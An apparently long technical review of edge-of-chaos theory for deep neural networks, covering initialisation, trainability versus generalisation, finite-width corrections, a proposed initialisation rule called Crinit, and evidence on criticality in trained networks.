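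Philipp's example of a bad critical network uses an activation function that zigzags around 1 with slopes of 1 and −1. Every squared slope is 1, so a weight variance of 1 puts the network exactly on the edge. But if the zigzag runs between 0.9 and 1.1, the output variance is only 0.0033, and a single layer has a coefficient of about 17. In two-layer networks, Philipp found that a finer zigzag raised the test error without changing the size of the gradients. Nobody would choose this function in practice, but deep ReLU networks with He initialisation have a milder form of the same problem. Their coefficient grows in proportion to depth, and in Philipp's tests their error also rose with depth, although their gradients shrank only slightly.

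Philipp therefore regards order and chaos as two separate faults. Ordered networks have too much bias, meaning that their outputs share a large common part and differ little between inputs. Chaotic networks can become too nonlinear. On the edge, both bias and nonlinearity grow with depth, but more slowly than exponentially. Philipp prefers mild chaos, with little bias and the nonlinearity spread evenly over the layers.

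### A test on 1,302 architectures

To test whether the coefficient predicts performance, Philipp randomly generated 750 fully connected architectures, 250 for each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST and a small set of non-image data. The architectures had 3 to 49 layers and about a million parameters each, with various activation functions, normalisation layers and skip connections. Philipp trained each one 40 times from the same initial weights, with a different starting learning rate each time, and kept the run that did best on separate validation data. In a second study, Philipp trained 552 convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with 20 learning rates each, but chose the learning rate by test error because there was no validation set.

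The coefficient before training correlated with test error after training at between 0.54 and 0.67 across the three datasets and the convolutional study. In each case, the architectures with the lowest errors had started with a coefficient between about 1 and 5, though some networks in that range learned nothing. All but one of the architectures that started with a coefficient above 100,000 did no better than guessing.

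Philipp warns that the size of such correlations depends on the mix of architectures. This mix included networks with extremely large coefficients, whose failure probably explains much of the correlation. But even among fully connected networks with coefficients between 1 and 100, those with smaller coefficients tended to do better.

Philipp also retrained the fully connected CIFAR-10 and non-image networks to minimize training error, using 60 learning rates and 64-bit arithmetic. Several networks with enormous coefficients then fitted their training data perfectly or almost perfectly, although they were useless on new data. Schoenholz and colleagues had written that arbitrarily deep networks can train only close to criticality. Philipp contacted them and confirmed that they had not tried very small learning rates.

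### Training and generalising pull in different directions

Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, had already given a theoretical account of this split, and Schoenholz had also worked on the original training maps. Their tool was the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the network's output for another. For inputs x and x′ it is

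Θ(x, x′) = Σ_θ (∂f(x)/∂θ)(∂f(x′)/∂θ),

where the sum runs over all weights and biases θ. In 2018, Arthur Jacot and co-workers showed that in an infinitely wide network this kernel stays constant throughout training.

Training then becomes a linear problem. With m training examples, the kernel forms an m × m matrix, and each eigenvector is a pattern of errors that shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, and the smallest determines how long the slowest pattern takes to shrink. Their ratio, the condition number, measures how hard the network is to train. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the kernel determines the weights.

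For a single input, each layer multiplies the kernel by χ₁ and adds the signal size q*. For two different inputs, each layer multiplies the kernel by the slope of the correlation recursion and adds the mean product of the two inputs' preactivations.

In the ordered phase, all entries of the matrix approach the same value, q*/(1 − χ₁). A training step on any example then changes the outputs for all examples by nearly the same amount. The network quickly learns the average label, but the time it needs to tell examples apart grows exponentially with depth. The small differences that remain between entries still reflect how similar the inputs are, so an ordered network could also generalise if it could be trained.

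In the chaotic phase, the diagonal entries of the neural tangent kernel grow exponentially with depth while the others stay finite. In a 100-layer tanh network with a χ₁ of 1.05 and a bias variance of 0.05, a training step on one example changes the output for that example more than a hundred times as much as the output for an unrelated one. The kernel's condition number approaches 1, which is ideal for training, because the network can fit each example without disturbing the rest. For the same reason, training has almost no effect on the network's outputs for new inputs. Xiao and colleagues compare such networks to hash functions, which turn similar inputs into unrelated codes.

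On the edge, the diagonal entries grow by q* per layer and reach lq* at layer l. By then the dissimilarity of two different inputs has fallen to about 1/(κl), so the slope of the correlation recursion is 1 − 2/l. If the off-diagonal entries equal a·lq*, the recursion requires a = 1 − 2a, so a is 1/3. Because a does not depend on depth, the condition number settles at (m + 2)/2, or 501 for 1,000 examples. Predictions for new inputs fade only as 1/l. In this theory, the edge is not the best starting point for training or for generalising, but it is the only one at which neither gets exponentially worse with depth.

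The largest usable learning rate stays roughly constant with depth in the ordered phase, falls in inverse proportion to depth on the edge, and falls exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that training speed on the edge depends on the product of learning rate and depth. A very deep chaotic network will therefore look untrainable at a learning rate that suits a critical network.

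To test the theory, Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 400 combinations of weight variance and depth, at a tenth of the predicted maximum learning rate. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy but only about 10% test accuracy, no better than guessing. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, but the networks generalised better. The depth limit for generalising in the chaotic phase followed the scale 1/ln(χ₁/χ_c*), where χ_c* is the slope of the correlation recursion at c*. For the 100-layer tanh example, this scale is only about 11 layers.

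A thousand images are easy to memorise, and kernel theory applies only while the kernel stays constant during training. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that in the chaotic phase the kernel changes considerably, and more so in deeper networks, so the theory holds there only when the depth is small relative to the width. The evidence that deep chaotic networks memorise without generalising therefore comes mainly from experiments, including Philipp's.

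Failure in the ordered phase may be easier to repair. Xiao and colleagues calculate that dropout in the last hidden layer alone can keep the condition number finite in this phase. Philipp got strongly ordered networks to train and generalise by removing the common part of the outputs, modifying gradient descent to match, and using enough numerical precision.

### Why strongly chaotic networks generalise badly

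Another explanation starts from the functions that a random network tends to compute. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied wide networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes. In a random ReLU network, the nearest string with a different label is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away, which is about 5 flips for 1,000 bits. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the nearest one would usually be a single flip away. In a tanh network, the distance can shrink exponentially with depth, because it is inversely proportional to the factor by which the whole network stretches small distances.

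In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained ten-layer tanh networks on rules that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. They trained each network on 64 strings and tested it on the other 64. Networks with a weight variance of 1 and of 64 both fitted the training strings perfectly, but those with a variance of 64 made many more errors on the test strings when the rule was simple. Both groups did badly when the rule was very complex.

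The number of possible rules roughly doubles with each extra bit needed to describe them, so nearly all the rules that fit the training strings are complicated. At a weight variance of 1, random networks are biased toward simple rules strongly enough to cancel this effect. At a variance of 64, the simplest rules are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but there are so many complicated rules that together they are more likely. Training with gradient descent did not overcome this.

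At a weight variance of 64, χ₁ is about 4.5, so ten layers multiply small squared distances by more than a million. The comparison is therefore good evidence against strong chaos, but it does not show whether the best starting point is at the edge, in the ordered phase or in mild chaos.

### Smaller initial weights in language models

Recent work on language models challenges the standard initial weights by using smaller ones. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave each weight a standard deviation of N^(−γ), where N is the number of inputs to the layer. The usual γ of 1/2 corresponds to a scaled weight variance σ_w² of 1. At γ = 1, σ_w² is 1/N, or about 0.0005 for 2,048 inputs, which would put a plain tanh network far inside the ordered phase.

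At first, the benefit almost disappeared in larger models. Going from 1/2 to 1 lowered the validation loss by 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. Hang and colleagues attributed this to the normalisation layers and the attention mechanism. The normalisation layers add 10⁻⁵ to a signal's variance and divide by the square root of the sum. With small weights, the variance is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the added constant dominates the sum. Small weights also concentrated too much attention on the first token.

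Cutting the constant to 10⁻¹² and adding gates to the attention heads barely helped at γ = 1/2, but restored the benefit at γ = 1. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 25.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 22.5 for standard weights. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 2.7% to 7.6%. Both models were weak, however, and the one with standard weights scored about as well as guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options.

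Shrinking the weights further, with γ above 1, raised the loss again. Hang and colleagues calculate that at γ = 1 the branches together add a signal about as large as the one already on the skip path. Larger weights let the branches dominate, while smaller ones let the input pass through the network almost unchanged. This balance resembles the older rule of scaling branches by 1/√L, which keeps the total growth of gradients bounded. The result is therefore evidence against the standard weight variance in transformers, but not against keeping the whole network near criticality.

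Hang and colleagues, however, attribute the benefit to the order in which the model learns rules, not to steady gradients. At γ = 1, the rows of the weight matrices first lined up along a few shared directions and later spread out into more, which they argue leads the model to try simple rules before complicated ones. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) had found a similar preference for reasoning over memorising in transformers with small initial weights. Both papers concern feature learning, in which a network changes its internal representations during training. This cannot happen when the neural tangent kernel is constant, so the kernel results cannot show which initial weights generalise best in networks that learn features.

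### What mean-field theory can answer

Defenders of the edge can reply that Schoenholz and colleagues proposed it only as a necessary condition for training, so a critical network that performs badly does not refute their claim. A deep chaotic network that fits its training data is a counterexample, unless the condition is restricted to ordinary learning rates and numerical precision. Generalisation, rather than trainability, may well limit the depth of chaotic networks.

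A better reply is that mean-field theory can calculate the nonlinearity coefficient too. For a wide network with a steady signal size, Philipp's own mean-field estimate reduces to

NLC² = χ₁^L / (1 − c_L),

where c_L is the correlation that two unrelated inputs reach after L layers. The numerator is the factor by which the network multiplies small squared distances, and the denominator is the share that it keeps of large ones. The table applies this formula to several designs, including the tailored rectifier and Deep Kernel Shaping, for which the slope of the whole network's similarity curve replaces χ₁^L.

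| Network | Growth of small squared distances | Share left of large ones | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU on the edge, 100 layers | 1 | 0.004 | 16 |
| Tanh on the edge, bias variance 0.05, 100 layers | 1 | 0.06 | 4 |
| Tailored rectifier on the edge, 100 layers, target correlation 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Tanh with χ₁ = 1.05, bias variance 0.05, 100 layers | 130 | 0.27 | 22 |
| SELU with χ₁ = 1.07, 50 layers | 31 | 1 | 5.6 |
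| Deep Kernel Shaping, slope 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.2 |

Three of these networks are exactly on the edge, yet their coefficients range from 3.2 to 16, so Philipp's objection to χ₁ = 1 as a sufficient target still stands. The objection also fits the ImageNet results, where the tailored rectifier clearly beat ordinary ReLU at the same χ₁. The design of those two methods already reflects this point, since it uses mean-field theory to control the similarity curve of the whole network.

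The preference for chaos is limited to networks such as the SELU example, whose 50 layers span only about 3.4 gradient depth scales, well within the range where the training maps allow learning. At this distance from the edge, the label "chaotic" is a poor guide to how a network will behave.

The complaint about definitions is only partly fair. "Signal propagation" is a loose phrase, but the recursions and depth scales behind it are exact at infinite width. Researchers have also extended the theory to transformers, although each new architecture still needs its own derivation. The coefficient is more practical in this respect, because researchers can estimate it for almost any network by sampling outputs and slopes. But it doesn't identify the best starting point either. Philipp tried to narrow the recommended range of 1 to 5 and could not, because different types of architecture did best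 at different values.

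## Where the edge lies in networks of real width

The formula for the edge of chaos is exact only for infinitely wide layers, but the 96-layer networks that were initialized at the edge and failed to train had 64 neurons per layer. In a layer of N neurons, an average over the layer typically differs from its expected value by a relative error of about 1/√N. This error has little effect in a single layer, but it compounds across successive layers.

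### Why depth over width matters

The simplest case is a linear network of width N with a weight variance of 1 and no biases. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by the average of N squared standard normal variables, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2/N. At a width of 64, a layer typically raises or lowers the squared distance by about 18%. Over L layers, the logarithms of these factors add up, and their sum has a variance of about 2L/N. This variance depends only on the ratio L/N, so that ratio measures how far a network departs from the infinite-width theory.

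The fluctuations also push the squared distance in a typical network below the mean. In the earlier example with factors of 1.1 and 0.9, most networks lost 1% of the squared distance every two layers while the mean stayed the same. Raising both factors by about 0.5% stops the loss but makes the mean grow. In general, the average logarithm of a fluctuating factor is lower than the logarithm of its average by about half the factor's relative variance. In the linear network, this gap is 1/N per layer. At a width of 64, the typical squared distance falls to 22% of its original value over 96 layers, while the mean stays constant.

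Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, Tax and Loog describe a similar gap in *The Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Deep ReLU Networks*. They find that the variance measured on a finite data set moves further from the constant theoretical value as depth increases. According to the formula that Caesar uses for ReLU, the typical squared signal in a network with He initialisation and 64 neurons per layer falls to 2% of its starting value after 100 layers.

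### A shift that the calculations missed

Physicists usually correct an infinite-size theory with a series of ever smaller terms. Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin developed such a series for deep networks in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022). They start from the bell-curve distribution of the sums in the first layer and calculate how each later layer adds small departures from it. The size of the corrections depends on L/N, the ratio of depth to width.

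Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, expanded in the same ratio but treated the whole network as a field theory, using Feynman diagrams to organise the terms. To first order in L/N, the corrections changed the depth scale but did not move the critical point, where that scale diverges. They had expected finite width to move this point, and they advised scepticism about the result because their series breaks down there. Terin's *Gauge-covariant stochastic neural fields* (2026) also found no shift at first order.

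Simulations, however, have found the transition at a larger weight variance than the theory predicts, and the gap shrinks as networks get wider. But Grosvenor and Jefferson cite one experiment with 784 neurons per layer in which the edge appeared at a weight variance of about 1.55, below the predicted 1.76.

### Similarity as an absorbing state

Some of the simulation evidence comes from *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2025). An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave, such as the state of the contact process in which every node is inactive. If two inputs produce identical signals at one layer, the signals stay identical at every later layer. Perfect similarity is therefore an absorbing state of a network of any width.

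Tamai and colleagues measured the Lyapunov exponent of tanh networks over 100,000 layers, with a bias variance of 0.09. At infinite width, the exponent turns positive at a weight variance of 1.95. In their narrowest networks, it stayed negative at every weight variance they tried, so these networks showed no chaotic phase. With 50 neurons per layer, the exponent was already close to the infinite-width curve.

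They also placed networks exactly on the infinite-width edge and followed the dissimilarity ρ of two unrelated inputs, averaging over 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 50 to 400. When they plotted Nρ against l/N, where l is the layer number, the curves for different widths fell on top of one another. A simple equation describes the shared curve:

dρ/dl = −(μ/N)ρ − κρ².

The second term is the slow drift of similarities that occurs on the edge even at infinite width. The first term exists only at finite width and eventually makes the dissimilarity decay exponentially. Tamai and colleagues could not calculate μ but estimated it at 0.66 from a fit, so the exponential decay takes over after roughly 1.5N layers.

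They recommend a width of at least μL, which is 66 neurons for 100 layers. This standard is loose, since at exactly that width their equation puts the last layer's dissimilarity at about 58% of its infinite-width value. The fitted μ also rises with κ along the critical line, so a more nonlinear starting point needs wider layers.

Convolutional networks behave differently because each position in a layer affects only nearby positions in the next. The transition still follows mean-field theory when the number of channels is unlimited, but measurements with 5 or 10 channels fitted the exponents of directed percolation, the universality class of a contact process in which nodes activate only their near neighbours. If this holds generally, these networks need a different ratio from L/N. For one-dimensional inputs with n positions, it would be L/n^1.58, so doubling the input length would allow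 about three times the depth.

The fit was imperfect close to the transition, and the researchers chose the critical weight variance that made the curves overlap. For one-dimensional inputs, that variance was 1.98, slightly above the infinite-width value of 1.95.

### The boundary in a single network

Averaging over thousands of networks hides how irregular the boundary can be in a single network. In *Revisiting Deep Information Propagation*, D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent two random inputs through networks with 1,000 layers of 100 neurons each and measured how far apart the signals ended up. They repeated this over a fine grid of weight and bias variances. The boundary they found was ragged and showed new detail each time they zoomed in, whereas the infinite-width boundary is a smooth curve.

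They measured the raggedness by covering the boundary with small boxes. Halving the side of the boxes doubles the number needed to cover a smooth curve, which has dimension 1, and quadruples the number needed for a filled area, which has dimension 2. For the boundary in fully connected networks, halving the side multiplied the number by about 3.6, which corresponds to a dimension of 1.85. The dimension was about 1.8 for convolutional networks, and 1.6 in a similar test with gradients in networks with 400 layers of 50 neurons.

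These values are probably high, because D'Inverno and colleagues tried many thresholds for how large a final distance counts as chaotic and reported the highest dimension. Their networks were also ten times as deep as they were wide. Over 1,000 layers, a 0.1% increase in the average stretch per layer multiplies the final distance by about e, so tiny changes in the variances can move a network across the boundary.

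The irregularity matters little to a designer, who chooses the variances before drawing the random weights. Another draw would change the ragged details, and the maps approached the smooth infinite-width curve as the width grew from 20 to 1,000. A designer can instead use the position of the boundary in a typical network.

### The distance as a random walk

Caesar calculated this position in November 2026. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by

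σ_w² × (1/N) Σ_j φ′(h_j)² η_j²,

where η_j is the difference between the two inputs at neuron j, scaled to unit variance. At infinite width this factor is always χ₁. At finite width it varies, so the logarithm of the squared distance takes a random step at each layer and performs a random walk through the network. The average step, or drift, is

ln χ₁ + a₁/N,

and the variance of the walk grows by b₁/N per layer.

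Most of a₁ comes from the rule about half the relative variance, which contributes −½(3E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1). This is −1 for a linear network and about −1.5 for a tanh network on the infinite-width edge at a bias variance of 0.05. Fluctuations in the signal size and chance alignment between the difference and the signal bring a₁ for the tanh network to −1.68, and the corresponding b₁ is 4.0.

A typical network is at the edge of chaos when the drift is zero. Since a₁ is negative, χ₁ has to be slightly above 1, about 1.027 at a width of 64. At this bias variance, ln χ₁ rises by about 0.21 for each unit of weight variance, so the edge moves up in weight variance by about 8/N, where N is the number of neurons per layer. This gives a shift of 0.12 at a width of 64, 0.03 at 256 and 0.008 at 1,000. In Caesar's simulations the shift agreed with the formula at widths of 256 and above, and was 0.14 at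 64. With orthogonal weights the shift was about four times smaller.

The shift is larger at the zero-bias end of the critical line, where χ₁ changes little with the weight variance. The edge moves from 1 to 1.31 at a width of 64 and to 1.13 at 256, so the shift shrinks only as 1/√N.

Gradients follow the same random walk. In a tanh network with 64 neurons per layer and a bias variance of 0.05, on the infinite-width edge, backpropagation through 96 layers shrinks the squared gradient to a median of 0.08 times its original size. A few networks with very large gradients raise the mean to 1.6. On the corrected edge, the median is 0.83, and it would be closer to 1 without the approximation in the 8/N formula. These figures are for gradients with a random direction at the output, but gradients of a classification loss on MNIST behaved almost identically.

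Inputs to the same network need not all behave alike. Caesar sent 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1,000 networks, with 200 layers of 64 neurons, on the infinite-width edge. The distance shrank for 93% of the pairs. About 40% of the variance in the final log-distance was common to all pairs in a network, and the rest was specific to the pair. The drift therefore describes most of what happens within one network as well as across many.

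### Why the two sides disagreed

The random walk explains most of the dispute. On the infinite-width edge, the squared distance shrinks in a typical network, but its mean over networks grows. The critical point is therefore slightly below that edge for the mean and above it for a typical network. The perturbative calculations concern averages over networks, so they could not have revealed the shift in a typical network.

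They also missed the smaller shift in the mean. Moving the critical point multiplies the signal after l layers by a factor such as e^(cl/N) for some constant c. At moderate depth this factor is close to 1 + cl/N, so the shift looks like a small correction to the signal rather than a new critical point. The two expressions differ noticeably only when the depth is comparable to the width, where a first-order series is no longer accurate.

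Tamai and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this account, even though their mean dissimilarity decayed faster than in the infinite-width theory. The simulations started with unrelated inputs, for which the term κρ² matters. This term reduces large dissimilarities proportionally more than small ones, so it limits dissimilarity in the few networks that would otherwise have raised the mean.

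The drop of 0.21 in the experiment with 784 neurons per layer remains unexplained. At that width, Caesar's formula moves the edge up by only 0.01, and the critical point of the mean moves down by even less.

### Choosing a point on the edge

Correcting for width does not determine which point on the critical line to use. A larger signal size q* makes a network more nonlinear but also makes similarities converge faster. Tamai and colleagues argue from the neural tangent kernel that κL must be neither too small nor too large. A network on the edge with a very small κL trains slowly, as if it were in the ordered phase, and one with a very large κL generalises poorly, like a chaotic network. However, the range they derive for κL spans at least two orders of magnitude.

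Caesar narrowed the choice by measuring how much a network's last layer reveals about the original similarity of two inputs. He sent 128 pairs of inputs, with dissimilarities from 0.001 to 1, through the same random tanh network and fitted a smooth curve to the final dissimilarities against the initial ones, on logarithmic scales. If the curve is steep and the points scatter little around it, the initial similarity can be recovered accurately from the last layer. Treating the curve as signal and the scatter as noise gives a rough estimate, in bits, of the information that survives.

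Along the infinite-width edge, the information stayed level as q* increased from near zero, and then fell. The level part depended only on N/L and was about

½ log₂(1 + 1.2N/L).

This is 0.88 bits for 32 layers of 64 neurons and 0.42 bits for 96 layers. ReLU networks preserved less, by a factor of 1.3 to 4.6.

The information began to fall once the network had compressed the range of dissimilarities by a factor of about e, which happens when κL is about 2. After L layers, a dissimilarity ε becomes ε/(1 + κεL). With κL = 2, a dissimilarity of 1 therefore shrinks to about a third, while one of 0.001 hardly changes, so the ratio between them falls by a factor of about 3. Caesar calls this limit the compression budget. It was measured rather than derived, but training tests also gave the best accuracy at or slightly below it.

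The resulting initialisation rule, Crinit, has three steps:

1. Choose the largest q* within the compression budget.
2. Set the weight variance to e^(−a₁/N)/E[φ′²], which is the infinite-width value with the width correction, and choose the bias variance that keeps the signal size at q*. If this would require a negative bias variance, use zero biases and the corrected end of the critical line.
3. Scale the first layer's weights so that the signal has size q* from the first hidden layer onwards. For tanh this makes them smaller than under the standard rules.

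With 64 neurons per layer, the rule gives a weight variance of 1.50 and a bias variance of 0.0065 for 32 layers. For 96 layers, it falls back to zero biases and a weight variance of 1.31. Leaky ReLU has no steady signal size to choose, so Crinit adjusts the function's slope for negative inputs to meet the budget.

### What the correction is worth in training

The table adds Crinit and narrower networks to the earlier results from Caesar's MNIST tests. Each figure is the average test accuracy of a hundred networks. The first row uses Yann LeCun's older rule, a weight variance of 1 with zero biases. The second makes only the small change needed to keep the typical signal from shrinking in a linear network. The third uses Crinit's choice of q* and first layer but the infinite-width formula for the edge.

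| Initialisation | Width 64, 32 layers | Width 64, 96 layers | Width 32, 32 layers | Width 32, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, LeCun | 94.4% | 71.3% | 89.9% | 30.7% |
| Tanh, LeCun with width correction | 94.5% | 74.4% | 90.9% | 40.8% |
| Tanh, infinite-width edge at the chosen point | 95.1% | 89.3% | 93.3% | 68.4% |
| Tanh, Crinit | 95.2% | 90.3% | 93.3% | 66.0% |
| Leaky ReLU, Crinit | 94.0% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 89.4% |

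At a width of 64 and a depth of 96, Crinit's accuracy is 19 percentage points higher than that of LeCun's rule, but 18 of them come from the chosen point and the first layer. The width correction adds 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2, so it may have no effect. In a larger comparison, with a thousand 32-layer networks for each rule, the corrected and uncorrected versions reached the same accuracy, but the corrected networks needed about 4% fewer steps to reach 85% training accuracy. At a width of 32, where the correction is twice as large, they needed 11% fewer.

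The ratio L/N predicts which networks are hard to train. *Scaling and Resizing Symmetry in Feedforward Networks* (Cardona, 2023) reports that halving the width of a critical network did little harm to learning. The table shows the same at 32 layers, where Crinit's tanh networks lose about 2 points when their width is halved, but at 96 layers they lose 24.

When a network has three times as many layers as neurons per layer, no tanh rule in the table works well. The infinite-width edge shrinks the typical squared distance by a factor of more than 30 across the network, while the corrected edge uses nearly twice the compression budget. Leaky ReLU avoids this conflict because its compression depends on its slope, not on signal size. Its averages at 96 layers exclude the roughly one-fifth of networks that diverged at the chosen learning rate. At a width of 64, a lower rate prevented the divergence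 and gave 91.1%.

Part of the benefit that seems to come from the edge of chaos comes from the first layer. Under plain gradient descent, the size of an update does not depend on the size of the weight, so smaller weights change faster in relative terms. Crinit's first-layer weights are 2.8 times smaller than the standard ones in a 96-layer network. In a small test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, this first layer raised validation accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%. Shrinking the input instead, which produces the same signals before training but smaller relative steps, gave 82.5%. The gain therefore came from the first layer learning faster, not from the initial size of its signals.

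On the same data set, Caesar also searched for the best weight variance in tanh networks with zero biases. The search gave 1.19 and 1.41, neighbouring grid values on either side of the corrected edge at 1.31. This fits the theory, but larger weights also increase q*, so the result does not isolate the effect of width. With Crinit's first layer, the 96-layer networks from this search reached 80.0% after two epochs, compared with 79.8% for Crinit itself. In these tests, Crinit's advantage over a well-tuned weight variance with the same first layer was that it needed no search.

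## Whether trained networks sit at a critical point

The strongest version of the principle is that learning itself moves networks to a critical point. Packard made a similar claim about evolving automata, and some neuroscientists believe something similar about brains.

### Sandpiles and brains

The standard example of self-organised criticality is a sandpile model that Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published in 1987. Grains fall one at a time on random squares of a grid. A square with four grains topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may then topple too. Grains that cross the border leave the pile. When the grid is nearly empty, most grains stay where they land and the pile grows. When it is overloaded, a single grain can set off an avalanche that carries many grains over the border. The pile therefore settles between these extremes, where one more grain may move nothing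 or almost everything, and avalanche sizes follow a power law. It reaches this state without anyone adjusting a parameter, as long as grains arrive slowly enough for each avalanche to finish before the next grain falls.

A simple model of an avalanche is a branching process, in which each active unit activates σ others on average. Activity soon dies out if this branching parameter is below 1 and can grow without limit if it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the probability of an avalanche of size S falls as S^(−3/2), so an avalanche of size 1,000 is about 32 times as rare as one of size 100. The probability of a duration D falls as D^(−2).

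In 2003, Beggs and Plenz reported such avalanches in slices of rat brain. They recorded voltages with electrodes, divided time into short bins, and counted each run of active bins between two silent ones as an avalanche. According to *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain*, they found a size exponent of about 3/2 and a branching parameter of 1, and their data suggested a duration exponent of 2. Many researchers took this as a sign that the brain operates at a critical point.

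Such a state should have practical benefits. In Beggs and Plenz's simulations of feedforward networks, a branching parameter near 1 gave the best information transmission without runaway activity. Another benefit is a wide dynamic range, which means that the network can distinguish stimuli across a wide range of strengths. Faint stimuli die out before they produce a response when connections are weak, but even faint stimuli produce nearly the maximum response when connections are strong.

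### Following networks through training

Chaos is a property of a rule applied repeatedly, but an image classifier runs only once per image. Feng, Zhang and Lai (2020), in *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, therefore built networks in which a late hidden layer has as many values as the input image. They could then feed that layer's output back in as input hundreds of times and see whether two nearly identical images converged.

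Researchers trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST for 20 epochs. Applying the network's map repeatedly led to a single resting state early in training, then to repeating cycles, and later to chaos. The test loss was lowest at epoch 7, close to the onset of chaos. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 performed best at epoch 5, also near the onset. ResNets and the more densely connected DenseNets approached the edge from the chaotic side as their accuracy rose. Some deep DenseNets stayed chaotic unless the researchers added weight decay or dropout.

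The best evidence in the paper is that networks of such different designs were at the critical value at their best epoch. Any quantity that rises during training has some value at that epoch, but there is no obvious reason for it to be the critical one across these designs. This evidence is weaker for the ResNets and DenseNets, because Feng and colleagues trained each of those only once. With further training, the simpler networks moved past the edge into chaos and overfitted.

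Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, studied a network whose edge of chaos can be calculated from a formula. The network had one hidden layer of 784 tanh neurons, which puts the edge at a weight variance of 1. They started the weight variance at 0.25 and trained the network on Fashion-MNIST. The variance rose linearly up to the edge, at a rate proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, and test loss was lowest when the variance was around 1.

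To stop the rise, they then added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They had predicted a strength of 0.00005 by balancing growth against shrinkage, but 0.00009 held the variance at 1 and also gave the highest test accuracy. However, weight decay is a standard remedy for overfitting, so one would expect some intermediate strength to work best even if criticality played no part. It is also unclear why the edge should matter so much for a layer that the network applies only once, since raising the weight variance from 1 to 1.2 increases small squared distances by at most 20% in a single pass.

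The edge of stability, which is easily confused with the edge of chaos, concerns training steps rather than layers. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature a, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa. The steps overshoot by growing amounts once a exceeds 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) describes the edge of stability as the regime in which the largest curvature of the loss settles at this threshold. The paper also reports chaos in training, which is different from chaos across layers. At a large learning rate, two networks with almost the same initial weights moved apart exponentially for about 30 epochs.

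### Eighty image classifiers

The broadest study of trained networks is *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, by Simon Vock and Christian Meisel. They calculated two numbers for each of 80 ImageNet classifiers from a public library, including convolutional networks, ResNets and transformers. The branching parameter σ is the average size of the outputs divided by that of the inputs. The exponent λ₀ is the logarithm of the Jacobian's largest singular value, divided by the number of layers. The critical values are σ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.

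Over a decade of progress on ImageNet, networks' distance from both values fell by more than a factor of ten, and networks closer to these values were more accurate. In statistical models that allowed for differences between families of architectures, the two measures alone explained 32% to 50% of the variation in accuracy, while the number of parameters and the number of modules explained 7% to 20%.

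However, all 80 networks had a positive λ₀. Without networks on the other side of the critical point, the data cannot show whether accuracy peaks at λ₀ = 0 or keeps improving as networks become less sensitive to their inputs.

λ₀ is also an imperfect measure of distance from the edge of chaos, because it can vary with depth even among networks exactly on the edge. Lesser and Chowdhury note that the usual Lyapunov exponent at a steady signal size is half the logarithm of the stretch factor, so it is zero on the edge. That exponent reflects the average direction, while λ₀ reflects the most stretched one. For linear networks with wide Gaussian layers, exactly on the edge, λ₀ is 0.17 with 10 layers and 0.03 with 100. Vock and Meisel partly addressed this problem by also testing the singular value without dividing by depth, and it still predicted accuracy.

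A more serious problem is that both measures depend on the scale of the outputs. If we divide the weights and biases of a classifier's last layer by ten, the classifier still assigns the same label to every image, but σ and the largest singular value fall to a tenth of what they were. Rescaling this layer could therefore give any of the 80 networks a σ of exactly 1, or an average λ₀ of exactly 0, without changing its accuracy. Some modern training methods shrink the outputs. Label smoothing, for example, discourages a network from being extremely confident. Part of the historical trend could come from such methods rather than from how signals travel through the layers.

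The same doubt applies to a comparison that kept the architectures fixed. Many of the library's models have an original set of weights and a newer set from an improved training recipe. The newer weights were more accurate by a median of 2.8 percentage points, and most were closer to criticality on both measures. But the recipe changed several aspects of training at once, so the comparison can't show which change raised the accuracy.

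### Avalanches in untrained networks

*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* looks for avalanches directly, but at initialisation. Arsham Ghavasieh and five co-authors do not generally expect trained networks to remain near criticality, because a task introduces its own characteristic scales. Their work therefore supports a claim only about where to start training.

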